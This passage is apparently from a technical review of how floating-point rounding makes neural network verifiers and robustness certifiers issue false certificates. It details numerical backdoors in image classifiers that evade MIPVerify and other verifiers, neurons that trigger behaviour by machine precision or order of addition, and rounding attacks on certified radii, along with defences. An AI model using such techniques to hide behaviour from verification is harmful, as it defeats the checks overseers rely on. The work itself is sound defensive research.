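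A certificate for this network is also easy to refute by experiment. The corner pixel can range from 0 to 0.1, and the backdoor is active in the upper half of that range. A random image from the region therefore triggers it about half the time, and the chance that ten random images all miss it is about one in a thousand. Zombori and colleagues tried two standard methods that search for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. One follows the slope of the network's scores and succeeded on more than 30% of the images. The other starts from a random image and succeeded on more than 90%.

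So a few seconds of ordinary testing would have exposed an error that the proof missed. Such testing is worth doing, but it protects only against careless attackers. When Zombori and colleagues made the trigger more specific, the success rate of both searches fell back to its level on the unmodified network, below 3%. A trigger that depended on many pixels at once would defeat random sampling too.

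### Changing every weight a little

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight and bias before verifying the network. Each value changes by at most a fraction ε of its size, and they prefer ε = 10^-9.

The switch works only because w and −w cancel exactly. Suppose w = 2^54, and the random changes increase the positive weight by 3 parts in 10 billion and reduce the size of the negative one by 2 parts in 10 billion. The weights now leave a remainder of 5 parts in 10 billion of w, so the neuron adds up to roughly 9 million instead of 1. Losing the 1 to rounding no longer matters, so the verifier detects that the switch can be on and finds the counterexamples.

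The difference is just as likely to be negative. Then the sum is about −9 million, the ReLU turns it into zero, and C is zero for every input. This disables the backdoor, so the verifier correctly finds nothing. The defence therefore exposes the backdoor about half the time and disables it the other half. The sum could also fall between 0 and 1, where the 1 could still decide the result, but the chance of this is only about one in 50 million for these values of w and ε.

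The defence relies on ordinary networks tolerating such changes. They usually work about as well after a small disturbance to their weights, because training is itself noisy. The accuracy figures below are averages over ten disturbed networks. The last column gives the share of test images for which MIPVerify revealed the backdoor, using only disturbed networks in which the backdoor still worked.

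| Largest relative change to a weight | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, backdoored network | Backdoor revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 98.10% | 97.25% | 75.85% |
| 10^-6 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 91.03% |
| 10^-9 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.3% |

MIPVerify's verdicts on the original network did not change for any image at 10^-6 or 10^-9. Verification with Gurobi revealed the true behaviour of the small network and its disguised versions whenever the disturbance had left that behaviour intact.

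Oddly, the smallest change gives the best detection, and Zombori and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that larger changes leave larger remainders. In the digit classifier w is 10^17, so a change of 10^-3 leaves a sum of around 10^14, compared with 10^8 for a change of 10^-9, and numbers as large as 10^14 could cause the solver new numerical problems. Even at 10^-9 the verifier missed the backdoor on 1.7% of the images. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to accept the network, because a jump in adversarial error from 4.38% to nearly 100% would be obvious.

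There are two ways to deal with the half of cases in which the disturbance turns the backdoor off. The first is to repeat the verification with fresh random changes. After ten rounds, the chance that the backdoor was off every time is about one in a thousand. The second is to approve the disturbed network instead of the one the supplier submitted. If the changes disabled the backdoor, the approved network is harmless, and otherwise the verifier should find the backdoor. The second method takes less computation, but it works only if the user runs exactly the copy that the verifier checked.

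The value 10^-9 suits 64-bit arithmetic, which Zombori and colleagues assume for both the network and the solver. The change, ε, has to be small enough to leave the network's behaviour unchanged, but ε times w has to be much larger than 1. For w = 2^54 the product is about 18 million. In a verifier that uses 32-bit numbers, w = 2^25 would already be enough for rounding to lose the 1, and the product would be only about 0.03. The user would need a larger change, perhaps 10^-5, which the accuracy results suggest the original classifier would tolerate.

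### How far the defence goes

Zombori and colleagues present small random changes to the weights as a defence against "our particular attack" and conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible. The changes work because this attack needs two large weights to cancel exactly. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for a rounding error that survives small changes, and the paper does not rule out such an error.

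They also consider running the solver in higher precision than the network. This might catch the lost 1, but it would allow the opposite attack, where a designer provokes a rounding error that happens in the deployed network and not in the verifier. Other researchers built networks in 2025 that exploit such differences between machines. They conclude that a reliable verifier has to model the full implementation, including the number format and the order of every operation. Its certificates would then hold only for that implementation. If the order varies from run to run, a certificate would have to cover every possible order, and a single sum may have exponentially many.

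### Which other verifiers are exposed

In an appendix, Zombori and colleagues report running four other verifiers on the same networks. They used the public code without tuning it and call the results preliminary.

ReluVal, which computes interval limits with linear expressions and splits the input region, found the counterexample in the small network in every setting Zombori and colleagues tried. It could not process the digit classifier because it does not support convolutional layers. ReluVal probably succeeded on the small network because it rounds outward. If a verifier rounds upper limits up, 2^54 + 1 becomes 2^54 + 4, and subtracting 2^54 leaves 4. An upper limit of 4 for a neuron whose true maximum is 1 is loose but correct, so the verifier cannot conclude that the switch is always off. Zombori and colleagues nevertheless think an attack designed for ReluVal would probably succeed,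 because its code widens intervals by a fixed constant, whatever the size of the numbers, and does not account for rounding in the coefficients of the linear expressions.

Neurify, ReluVal's successor, is faster and passes linear problems to a solver. It missed the counterexample in the small network for radii above about 0.85. It also declared the backdoored classifier safe on all 1,000 images tested. This result may come from a bug in Neurify rather than from the attack, because some of the bounds it computed were infinite or "not a number".

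nnenum, which tracks the exact sets of values that each layer can produce, resisted the small network at first. It gave a false certificate after they added one neuron that kept the switch on only for inputs between 0.475 and 0.5. On the backdoored classifier it gave false certificates for 180 of 980 images and returned "unknown" for the other 800, with a limit of one minute per image.

RefinePoly's result is the most informative of the four. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly, whose bounds allow for floating-point error, with a MILP solver that decides cases the bounds leave open. It falsely certified 33 of the 980 images and failed to decide the rest. It gave far fewer false certificates than MIPVerify, which gave thousands, but DeepPoly's careful rounding did not prevent them in the combined tool.

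Later work by Tsao and Talbot (2026), *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, points to the same weak spot. They note that several tools based on bound propagation round their limits outwards, but that these tools typically call a MILP solver to become complete, and may then lose their protection against rounding error. In a preliminary test on a benchmark from the 2025 verification competition, they found unsound results from several leading verifiers. They did not test backdoored networks, so their result supports the general diagnosis but does not show how many current tools this switch would fool.

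Many verifiers do not account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum among those that still assume exact real arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Whether the switch works on each verifier depends on the order in which the program adds the 1, so an attacker would have to try it on each of them.

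## Networks that behave differently on different machines

The backdoored digit classifier passed because rounding in MIPVerify's solver dropped a 1 that the deployed network kept. A verifier that handled rounding correctly would have caught the backdoor. Two members of that group, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, then worked with Attila Szász on a harder case, in which the verifier correctly analyzes the real-valued network but its certificate is false on the machine that runs the network. In a 2025 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they conclude that no verifier they know of is sound for deployed networks.

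### What a certificate would have to cover

A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it certifies holds for the real-valued network, and practically sound if those properties hold for the deployed network. Practical soundness therefore depends on the environment, including the number format, rounding rule, hardware, software libraries and the order in which numbers are added.

Since the order can vary between runs, one input may have several possible outputs. Szász and colleagues do not ask how likely each output is. For each input x, they collect in a set R(x) every output that the environment can return with a probability above zero. If the output is the margin, the verification problem for the deployed network is to prove that

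z ≥ 0 for every z in R(x), for every input x in the region that the machine can represent.

Verifying the real-valued network means proving that m(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region, where m(x) is the margin in exact arithmetic. A tie counts as safe in both versions.

The deployed version of the property fails if any order of operations that can occur gives a negative margin, even one that comes up once in a million runs. But a violation at an input between two neighbouring floating-point numbers no longer matters, because the machine can never receive that input.

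A property can fail for the real-valued network and hold for the deployed one, because two scores that differ slightly in exact arithmetic may come out equal on the machine. The reverse can also happen, and it is more dangerous because a correct proof about the real-valued network then gives false assurance.

A verifier usually can't tell two implementations of the same network apart, because it reads a file that lists the layers and weights. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the common file formats for exchanging networks hide the number format and numerical optimisations of the final system. It gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign's output never falls as its input rises, but in a 32-bit implementation it sometimes does.

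### An interval that misses the machine's answer

Outward rounding is the standard protection against rounding error in a verifier. Szász and colleagues use a sum of fixed numbers to show where it fails. Every neuron computes a sum, so the same failure can occur in a network.

Suppose the verifier adds 1, 1 and 2^53 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, in the order (1 + 1) + 2^53. The first addition gives exactly 2. The second gives exactly 2^53 + 2, or 9,007,199,254,740,994, because the 64-bit format can represent even integers of this size. Outward rounding therefore changes nothing, and the lower and upper limits are both 2^53 + 2.

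Now suppose the deployed network computes (2^53 + 1) + 1. As in the earlier examples, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Adding the other 1 gives 2^53 again, which lies outside the verifier's interval.

The verifier computed the exact sum. Outward rounding covers only the rounding errors in the verifier's own order of operations, and that order produced none. The machine's error of 2 in 9 quadrillion matters if the next step subtracts 2^53, because the verifier then gets 2 and the machine gets 0.

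Szász and colleagues turn this example into three propositions about interval arithmetic with outward rounding.

Proposition 6.1 gives the cases in which the method is safe. The interval always contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses. It also contains the machine's result if the machine adds the same numbers in the same order and format. If both inputs to an addition lie within the verifier's limits, the machine's result does too, whichever way the machine rounds, because the verifier rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The same argument applies to each later addition. If the machine's order can vary, the lower limit still holds provided that the verifier computes it in the order that gives the machine's smallest possible result, and the upper limit holds if the verifier uses the order that gives the largest.

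Proposition 6.2 shows that this condition matters. If the machine may use any order, then under every standard rounding rule there are numbers and a verifier's order for which the machine's result can fall outside the verifier's interval. The sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 is an example under the usual rule. It is also an example for a machine that always rounds up, which would compute (2^53 + 1) + 1 as 2^53 + 4, above the verifier's upper limit.

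### Sorting the numbers does not help

A verifier could still be safe if it knew which order gives the smallest result. Proposition 6.3 shows that adding the largest numbers first does not always do so, even though that order made the 1s disappear in the example. One counterexample is 2^53 plus three copies of 1.25. The exact sum is 2^53 + 3.75, but just above 2^53, the 64-bit format can represent only even numbers.

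| Order | Step by step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 2^53 + 1.25 rounds to 2^53 + 2; adding 1.25 gives 2^53 + 4; adding 1.25 gives 2^53 + 6 | 2^53 + 6 |
| Smallest first | 1.25 + 1.25 + 1.25 = 3.75; 2^53 + 3.75 rounds to 2^53 + 4 | 2^53 + 4 |

Adding the largest number first gives the larger result here, because each 1.25 rounds up to 2. A verifier that relied on this order for its lower limit would miss the smaller result. Sorting by absolute value fails too, because the numbers are all positive and the order is the same.

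There are too many possible orders of addition to try them all. If a + b and b + a count as the same, there are three ways to add three numbers, about 34 million ways to add ten, and more than 10^184 ways to add a hundred. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. They cite a 2000 proof by Kao and Wang that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs. Good approximations may exist, but Szász and colleagues argue that an attacker could exploit any gap between the approximation and the true smallest or largest result.

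More advanced bound propagation has the same problem. When the inputs are fixed numbers, the linear expressions that CROWN and DeepPoly carry through the layers reduce to a plain sum, which a careful implementation evaluates with interval arithmetic in its own order. DeepZ, a related verifier, widens its limits at each addition by an amount proportional to the size of the numbers. This is enough for the example with two 1s but not for one with nine. If the verifier adds the nine 1s first and then 2^53, its lower limit stays above 2^53 even after the widening, but a machine that starts with 2^53 and adds the 1s one at a time returns 2^53.

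### Neurons that detect the machine

To test whether this matters for real verifiers, Szász and colleagues built neurons whose output depends on the environment. Each of these detector neurons receives a constant input of 1 on every connection, so it adds up its weights and bias. Let W be the smallest number to which adding 1 has no effect, which is 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^53 in 64-bit arithmetic.

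The precision detector computes W + 1 − W from left to right, with W = 2^24. The result is 0 on a 32-bit machine and 1 on a 64-bit machine.

The other three detectors respond to the order of operations:

- Order1 adds W/4 four times, then 1, then −W/4 four times, and repeats this 15 times. From left to right every 1 disappears and the result is 0. The exact value is 15.
- Order2 adds 1/256 to itself until it has 512 copies, then adds W and subtracts W. From left to right the result is 2, which is exact. If W comes early in the sum, the small terms disappear one by one and the result is 0.
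- Order3 adds 512 copies of 1, then adds W and subtracts W. From left to right the result is 512, which is exact. It is 0 only if W comes first or second.

They attached each detector to the MNIST classifier from the earlier backdoor study, so that the detector's output turns the same class-shifting backdoor on or off. All three order networks behave normally when they add from left to right.

Each network classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly with the backdoor off, the same as the original network, and 0.11% with it on. The 0.11% is 11 of 10,000 images, which the original network misclassifies and the shift happens to correct. For the precision networks, the number format alone determines which of the two accuracies applies.

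Szász and colleagues tested the order networks in eight environments on one desktop computer, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of hardware (an ordinary processor and a graphics processor) and two batch sizes (one image or ten at a time). Order1 misbehaved in five of the eight. On the graphics processor, its backdoor was on for single images and off for batches of ten, with either library. With Flux on the ordinary processor, the pattern was reversed. Changing only the batch size could therefore take the same network on the same computer from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

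Order2 misbehaved only with Flux on the graphics processor, one image at a time. Order3 misbehaved in none of the eight environments. Fast libraries often add numbers in blocks, and a block's subtotal of, say, 64 is large enough not to be lost to rounding when it is added to W. The 1s are lost only if a machine adds them to W one at a time, starting almost immediately.

### Ten verifier configurations

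Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images, with a radius of 0.1. These included MIPVerify, DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono (which combine DeepPoly and DeepZ, respectively, with a MILP solver), and several branch-and-bound verifiers, including components of α,β-CROWN. Every complete verifier found the original network robust on 97 of these images. A verifier that detected the backdoor should have certified none of the images for the backdoored network.

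| Network | Exact value of the detector | Real-valued network | Environments in which the backdoor switched on | Configurations that missed it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | normal | 32-bit | 10 |
| Order1 | 15 | misbehaves | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Order2 | 2 | normal | 1 of 8 | 6 |
| Order3 | 512 | normal | 0 of 8 | 10 |

The configurations that missed a backdoor generally certified about as many images for the backdoored network as for the original, 94 to 97 out of 100.

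The third column explains much of the pattern. Order1 misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so a verifier needs only theoretical soundness to reject it, and all ten configurations did. Rejecting it therefore doesn't show that a verifier is practically sound. The certificates for Order2 and Order3 are true of the real-valued network but false for at least one possible way of running it.

The four configurations that caught Order2 all come from ERAN, the toolkit that includes DeepPoly and DeepZ. They probably succeeded because these tools widen their limits slightly. Without the widening, the 512 small terms add up to exactly 2, and W + 2 is also exact, so the limits never include the machine's other answer, 0. With it, the lower limit on the small terms falls just below 2. Adding W and rounding down then gives W, and subtracting W gives 0. On Order3 the same widening is much too small, since it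 would have to stretch from 512 down to 0. Szász and colleagues call the successes on Order2 lucky accidents, because nothing in the method guarantees them.

In the precision test, Szász and colleagues gave the nine configurations that calculate in 64-bit arithmetic a network that misbehaves in 32-bit arithmetic. The tenth, a version of the β-CROWN verifier, calculates in 32-bit arithmetic, and they gave it a network that misbehaves in 64-bit arithmetic. The detector's exact value is 1, the same as its 64-bit result, so this second network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic. The certificates β-CROWN issued were therefore false even for the real-valued network. This fits Szász and colleagues' description of its code, which ignores numerical error altogether. The evidence for their main claim comes chiefly from DeepPoly and DeepZ, which allow for rounding but still missed two of the four networks.

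It is debatable whether a verifier should fail a test over Order3. Nobody has seen that network misbehave, and the certificates held in all eight environments. Szász and colleagues reply that listing every order a complex system might use is very hard, so a practically sound verifier must cover them all. Eight environments on one computer are too few to show that no machine uses the dangerous order. But a user who knows the order doesn't need a verifier that covers the others, and could rightly treat the rejection of Order3 as a false alarm.

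The networks are also easy to spot. Szász and colleagues admit that the huge weights are obvious and say their aim was theoretical. The backdoors don't depend on the input, so an ordinary accuracy test exposes them if it is run on the machine that will run the network, but may miss them on a different machine. A designer could get past even a test on the right machine by making the backdoor require both a particular number format and a bright corner pixel. Szász and colleagues suggest this combination but did not build it.

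### How much real machines disagree

The detectors turn a rounding difference into completely different network behaviour. Ordinary networks have no such detectors, so the differences between machines are small, but they are widespread. Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers with fixed weights and inputs on 75 hardware platforms, using the same version of the TensorFlow library. For a single model and input, the platforms produced up to 26 different sets of output scores.

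On the 64 platforms with ordinary processors, the main cause of the differences was the width of the instructions that process several numbers at once. A newer processor handles more numbers per instruction, so it groups the terms of a sum differently. The number of cores also mattered. One model gave five different outputs across the tested processors when it ran on two cores but three when it ran on 16, because each core's share of the work was then too small for the widest instructions.

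Graphics processors differed more. All 11 gave different outputs, apart from a few matches that depended on the model, and 39 of 99 results changed when the researchers repeated the calculation on the same device. This happened because, just before its first run, the software times several methods of computing each convolution and picks the fastest. It times each method only once, so other traffic in the computer can change which one it picks. On one NVIDIA card, 33 repetitions led to six different sequences of methods and four different outputs.

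Schlögl and colleagues saw no variation between repeated runs on any ordinary processor, and on graphics processors the variation disappeared once they controlled the choice of method. These measurements partly correct *No Soundness in the Real World*, which describes deployments as inherently random.

Other software adds up terms in whatever order the parallel threads finish, so the order is random. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects classification in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*. Two of the six researchers work for the chip maker Groq. The team first tested a classifier that adds up 1,000 products in 64-bit arithmetic and picks a class by the sign of the sum. For inputs exactly on the boundary, where the sum should be 0, changing the order moved the result by up to 3 × 10^-9 in either direction. As they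 moved the input away from the boundary in steps of 10^-12, errors became rarer, and after 2,400 steps none of the orders they tried changed the class.

A thousand repeated runs on a real graphics processor gave a narrower range of errors, and these stopped after 700 steps, so repeating a test on the actual machine can understate what the machine might do. The order also depends on what else the device is doing. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a second program that multiplied matrices on the same card and searched for the matrix size that most often pushed the result to the wrong side. With a well-chosen size, they got the class they wanted at least 82.7% of the time for vulnerable inputs, without changing the input or the network. On a shared cloud machine, another customer's program could change the result this way by accident.

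They repeated the attack on a ten-layer network that classifies scientific papers by their citations, and report that ignoring the order of operations can overstate accuracy under attack by up to 4.6%. The size of this effect is uncertain. In the case they single out, the average number of correct answers fell from 316 to 303 out of 500, a drop nearer 4% than 4.6%. The standard deviation across the 100 networks they trained was about 10 to 20 answers. In eight of the 20 combinations of attack method and strength, accuracy did not change.

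Attackers can exploit such differences without huge weights. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered standard image classifiers so that two NVIDIA graphics processors assign different classes to the same chosen image. They illustrate the underlying difference with a sum of 10,000 terms that should equal 1. An A100 card returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

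The attack alternates between two steps. It first uses ordinary training to move the chosen image almost onto the boundary between two classes. Then it reorders weights in ways that make no difference in exact arithmetic, or flips five bits in the weights, until the two cards classify the image differently. In 32-bit arithmetic, this succeeded in at least about 94% of attempts for every pair of devices that did not compute identically, and the altered networks typically kept 99.8% of the original performance.

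These backdoors would be much harder to notice than the detectors of Szász and colleagues, but each affects only the images that the attacker chose in advance. The success rate fell as the number of images rose, and the attack was ineffective with more than four. One further training step on clean data removed at least 94% of the backdoors. This defence, like the random weight changes that Zombori and colleagues proposed, requires the defender to alter the network before using it.

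### Would a fixed environment solve the problem?

The natural solution is to fix the environment. If the network always runs on the same processor, with the same software and order of operations, R(x) contains a single value that a verifier can target. Szász and colleagues agree that a fixed environment would be a great advantage. By Proposition 6.1, interval bounds that follow the machine's order, number format and rounding rule are practically sound. For a device with one type of processor and frozen software, fixing the environment may well be the most practical option.

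Someone first has to hold the environment constant, and the settings meant to do this do not always work. *EigenAI* (2026) warns that the deterministic options in PyTorch and TensorFlow cover only some operations. TensorFlow's option uses the first available convolution method instead of choosing one by a speed test. Schlögl and colleagues note that different graphics processors support different methods, so the first available method may differ between them.

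A library can run different routines from the ones a user requests. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, asked a standard library to run a network with a particular set of routines on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The library used its default routines instead and reported no error, so they discovered the substitution only from records of each run. On an installation where the requested routines did run, switching between the two sets changed the output scores for all 1,000 test images. No predicted class changed, but a certificate for an image near the boundary could depend on which set ran.

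Careful engineering can reduce these differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared a fixed configuration for matrix multiplication with software that picks the fastest configuration on each device. On a single card, 72 candidate configurations gave four different results. Three generations of graphics processor agreed to the last bit for all nine problem sizes with the fixed configuration, and for seven with automatic selection. This suggests that a fixed environment need not always mean a single type of hardware, although nine problem sizes are a small sample, and *EigenAI* still recommends using only one architecture. *TAO* (2025) describes the loss of speed and the engineering effort involved in removing this variation as non-trivial.

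A reproducible result is not enough for verification, because the verifier must also account for how the machine computed it. *Hawkeye* (2026), which tries to reproduce the arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix units exactly on an ordinary processor, notes that the programming interface reveals only part of how these units round. A verifier cannot follow an order of operations that the manufacturer doesn't disclose. A system can therefore give the same answer every time, and that answer can still lie outside the verifier's interval, as it does for the machine that always computes (2^53 + 1) + 1.

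Having to add numbers in the same order as the network also restricts the choice of verifier. Plain interval arithmetic can do this because it computes the same sums as the network, but its bounds are often too loose to prove anything, as the toy network showed. CROWN and DeepPoly substitute expressions back to the inputs, which produces sums that the deployed network never computes, so Proposition 6.1 does not directly cover them. The alternative is to derive bounds that hold for every possible order, which the same group took up in later work.

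A certificate for a fixed environment is valid only while that environment stays the same. A new driver, a different batch size or a replacement graphics card may change the order of operations, and the owner would have to verify the network again. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the outputs of language models, reports that most variation disappears when the model, software and device stay the same. Real services that mix software and several kinds of graphics processor, as the paper says they often do, have no single environment to certify.

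Whole-number arithmetic avoids much of this difficulty. Many small devices run networks whose weights and intermediate values have been converted to 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter unless a total becomes too large to store. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that an 8-bit network gave identical outputs on four Raspberry Pi boards with three types of processor, and with both sets of routines. Two larger networks also gave identical results on the two boards that could run them. The researchers also prove that, on these chips, a 32-bit total of up to 131,072 products cannot overflow. That is far more products than any single sum in these networks contains.

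Their result does not extend to all processors. Some Intel-type chips store the sum of each pair of products in a 16-bit number, whose largest value is 32,767, and replace any larger sum with that value. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900 becomes 32,767. Which pairs exceed the limit depends on how the software groups the products, so the order matters again. Newer chips with a different instruction avoid this.

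Szász and colleagues also mention arithmetic of this kind, in which the rounding error has a known limit, as another route to practical soundness. However, converting a network to 8 bits changes it. In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's tests, the conversion altered the predicted class for 2.7% of images with a small network and for 6.8% and 8.0% with the larger ones. A certificate for the original network therefore does not cover the 8-bit version, which the verifier has to analyse directly.

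## Robustness radii computed by formula, and a certifier with a machine-checked proof

The verifiers covered so far analyse the network afresh for every region. Other methods run the network on one input and apply a formula to its scores to compute a radius within which the class cannot change. This takes so little computation that a deployed system could attach a certificate to each answer it gives. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe a program of this kind whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. But the formulas and the proof concern real numbers, so rounding can make these certificates false too.

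### Dividing the margin by a sensitivity bound

A Lipschitz bound on the margin is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the margin by more than L × d. If the margin at an input is m, it stays positive at every distance below m/L, so the network is robust within that radius. The distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

L comes from the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the product of the hidden layers' norms limits how fast the last hidden layer's values can change. The margin between two classes is a weighted sum of those values, and L is the product of the norms times the length of the vector of weights in that sum.

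In the toy network from the first section, the hidden layer's matrix has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It maps the vector (1, 1), of length √2, to (2, −2), of length 2√2. No vector grows by a larger factor, so the matrix has norm 2. The output y = −p − q has weights (−1, −1), whose norm is √2. Multiplying the two norms gives L = 2√2, or about 2.83. At the input (1, 0.5), y is −1.5, which is 3.5 above the threshold of −5. Dividing this margin by L gives a certified radius of about 1.24.

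The nearest input that violates the property is 2.47 away, twice as far. The product of norms assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. But the toy network's first layer always moves the weighted sums of p and q in opposite directions, while the output changes most when both rise together. In a deep network this overestimate multiplies from layer to layer, and on a normally trained network the radius is usually too small to be useful. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published a training method in 2021 that keeps L small. Tobler and colleagues, and later Murray, certified networks trained this way.

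If a single-layer classifier picks a class by the sign of w·x + b, the distance from x to its decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

### Radii that round up

When a formula gives the exact robustness radius, rounding the result up makes the radius too large. Suppose w = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and the score w·x + b is 2. The true radius is 2/3. The nearest 32-bit number to 2/3 is about 0.66666669, which is slightly too large, so an input just beyond the boundary can lie inside the computed radius.

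*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) presents an attack that exploits this gap. The attack needs full access to the classifier and the certifier, but alters neither the network nor the starting image. It first finds the direction to the nearest point on the boundary. For a linear classifier this is the direction of w. A ReLU network is linear around any given input, so the attack uses the gradient of the score difference between the target class and the current class, and recalculates it as neurons switch on and off while the input moves. It then takes a step exactly as long as the computed radius, and tries many slightly different floating-point versions of that step until one changes the class.

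An exhaustive search would be hopeless, since the 64-bit format has about 131,000 numbers between 10 and 10 + 2^-32 alone and an image has hundreds of pixels. Standard attacks that follow the slope also miss these inputs, because some are inside the radius by a margin that appears only in the 13th decimal place.

Rounding can make the computed length of the step smaller than its true length, so Jin and colleagues count successes in two ways. In the weak threat model, the length computed by an ordinary software library must be within the radius. In the strong model, an upper bound on the true length must be within it. Only a success in the strong model proves the certificate mathematically false.

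In the weak model, the attack succeeded on more than 50% of random linear classifiers, up to 23% of MNIST images for a linear classifier, and up to 15% for a neural network certified by the bound propagation verifier β-CROWN. The rates in the strong model were lower but above zero. Verifiers like β-CROWN accept or reject a proposed radius instead of calculating one, so the attack first finds the smallest step that changes the class and uses it to derive the radius to attack.

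This attack is more general than Jia and Rinard's because it starts from ordinary images instead of darkened digits. A successful attack often reveals little danger, since a computed radius that exceeds the true one by 10^-13 makes almost no practical difference to the user. However, the rounding errors that the attack exploited ranged up to 10^3, and they grew with the number of input features and operations. Jin and colleagues found that subtracting 0.1 from the radius did not always stop the attack.

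Their repair computes the radius with interval arithmetic. For a linear classifier, the program divides a lower bound on the score by an upper bound on ‖w‖ and rounds the result down. In the example this gives 0.66666663, which is safe. The radius is then correct for the real-valued classifier, but not necessarily for the one the user runs, which also rounds.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gets a radius without looking at the weights. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common class. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If one class wins with a probability p above one half, the same class wins at every input within the radius

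σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the input's side of the boundary, the boundary is 1.28σ away, and the class keeps its majority until the input reaches the boundary. With any other classifier that gives the class 90% of the copies, the class keeps its majority for at least that distance.

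The program can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 3.8σ.

The proof assumes that moving the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies without changing its shape. Rounding breaks this assumption. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and an image has ten pixels, all equal to 0.5, with σ = 0.5. Every noisy pixel is then a multiple of 0.001, because noise of magnitude 0.1 or more is already a multiple of 0.001, and smaller noise gives a sum between 0.4 and 0.6, which the computer rounds to a multiple of 0.001. If the pixels equal 0.05 instead, many sums have magnitude below 0.1, where the computer keeps at least a fourth decimal place, and about 11% of the noisy pixels are not multiples of 0.001.

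Suppose the classifier answers A if all ten pixels are multiples of 0.001 and B otherwise. Every noisy copy of the first image gets A, and the formula certifies a radius of 1.9. About 68% of the noisy copies of the second image get B. The two images are 1.42 apart, so the certificate is false.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a simple example in which randomized smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26, although an input 0.8 away gets a different class. It also shows how to exploit this error to get false certificates for CIFAR10, and that commonly smoothed image classifiers do not meet the method's unstated assumptions.

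Their repair works on quantised inputs, such as images whose pixels take one of 256 values. Noise restricted to the same kind of grid can be added to these inputs without rounding. The method needs only a fair coin for randomness and runs at essentially the same speed as the unsound practice. For the classifiers they tested, the two gave very similar certificates. The flaw therefore seems to have done little harm on ordinary networks, and the repair has so few drawbacks that there is no good reason to keep the flaw.

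### Three flaws in a certifier without a proof

Certifiers can also fail for reasons other than a wrong formula. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to get false certificates from the certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published with their training method.

The first concerns the operator norm. The program estimates it with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10^-9 to the vector's length before rescaling the vector. For layers with small weights, this constant is larger than the length, so the estimated norm is too small and the radius computed from it is too large.

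Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy that had not been trained to be robust. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. An attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

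The second flaw was in how the code found the strongest competitor to the winning class. It excluded every class whose score equalled the highest one, instead of only the winning class. If all scores are equal, no competitor remains and the program certifies any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and this search worked on all three networks that Tobler and colleagues tried.

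The third flaw is rounding. For a network whose two weights are about 1.2 × 10^-38, the smallest normal 32-bit number, the program computed a Lipschitz bound of zero and certified every output at every radius.

### What Tobler and colleagues proved

They rewrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that code meets a written specification. The program's first stage computes a Lipschitz bound for every pair of classes, once per network. The second takes the scores for one input and certifies the radius e if the top score exceeds each other score by more than L × e, where L is the bound for that pair.

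Even when implemented correctly, the power method approaches the norm from below, so its estimates can be too small. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. Starting from (1, 1), the method's first three estimates are 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997. Starting from (0, 1), every estimate is 1.

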